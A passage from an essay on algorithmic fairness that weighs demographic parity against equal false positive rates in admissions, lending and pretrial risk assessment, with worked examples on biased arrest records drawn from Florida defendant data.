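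Gale and Marian chose parity because it is easy to explain and requires no assumption about where bias comes from. An applicant's family can understand "30% of applicants and 20% of places" much more easily than a difference in false positive rates. Not needing an assumption about bias is an advantage when measuring a gap, but less of one when closing it, because eliminating the whole gap makes sense only if the groups are alike or the school should treat them as if they were.

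Measuring parity also doesn't require a record of who succeeded. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends parity when biased measurement makes that record untrustworthy. Many employers have this problem because the managers who did the hiring also rate performance.

A parity check can catch discrimination that more sophisticated checks miss. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's postcode alone. Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, so the scores are calibrated. But if Black applicants mostly live in postcodes with high default rates, the bank can still refuse nearly all of them, including many who would repay. Comparing approval rates would reveal the gap, whichever piece of data stands in for race. Dwork and colleagues count this property in parity's favour.

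These advantages support using parity as a screen, roughly as US employment guidelines use selection rates. A screen will raise false alarms, as with the employer who hired four people from O under a uniform standard. It will also miss cases such as the employer who hired six from each group, so a gap of zero shouldn't end an inquiry when there are other reasons for suspicion.

### Defendants ranked by risk

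The argument for parity is weakest when a top-k list decides who goes to jail. Chouldechova considers parity well suited to employment and admissions but calls it "a difficult criterion to motivate" for predicting reoffending, and leaves it out of her analysis.

Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate what would happen if a court had to detain equal shares of Black and white defendants. In the Florida data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If the court would otherwise detain anyone whose risk of violent reoffending is at least 25%, the optimal thresholds for detaining equal shares would be 16% for one group and 31% for the other. The paper assigns the 16% threshold to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, because it then says that white defendants would face the stricter rule. With the thresholds corrected, the court would jail a white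 defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 28% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that releasing higher-risk Black defendants would also harm Black communities, since most victims of violent crime know the person who commits it.

Recorded reoffending counts arrests, not all crimes. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that these records are biased if police are more likely to arrest one group for the same offence, and that nobody can measure the true rate. If 60% of both groups reoffended, and police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones, the records would show rates of 51% and 39%, the same as in the Florida data.

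Unequal policing is a less believable explanation of the gap in rearrests for violent crime, because police would have to catch Black reoffenders 1.75 times as often as white ones, and researchers generally consider violent arrests less prone to bias than arrests for minor offences. The moral reading of *we're all equal* is still defensible, since Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helped create the difference. But ignoring it has different consequences in court than in admissions. A rejected applicant goes to another school, whereas a dangerous defendant who is released may harm someone.

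Gale and Marian report parity results for the Florida defendants and also offer false positive rates as an alternative target when outcome data are available. They replace the disparity vector with the differences between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate. The algorithm then looks for the bonus points that bring the rates together, and it reduced the difference over a range of cut-offs. This addresses ProPublica's original complaint and protects the people with the strongest grievance, those flagged as dangerous who did not reoffend.

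Equalising false positive rates instead of selection rates gives up parity's main advantage, which is that it doesn't rely on arrest records. Suppose both groups reoffend at 60%, and the tool flags 60% of true reoffenders and 30% of everyone else in each group. It flags 48% of each group, so parity holds and the treatment is equal. But the records count reoffenders whom the police missed as non-reoffenders, and the police miss more of them among white defendants. The measured false positive rate would be 40% for white defendants and 36% for Black defendants. Bonus points designed to equalise these rates would make a fair tool harsher on Black defendants. If the records were accurate, and the groups really did reoffend at different rates, parity would be the misleading target.

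Both measures also depend on whom the police arrest. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start charging more Black people with minor drug offences and then release them before trial as low-risk. Suppose the tool had flagged 180 of 490 Black defendants who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 37%. Adding 100 low-risk defendants who also did not reoffend would lower the rate to 31% without releasing any of the 180. The parity gap would also shrink, because the new arrests would raise the Black share of the pool and leave the flagged group unchanged.
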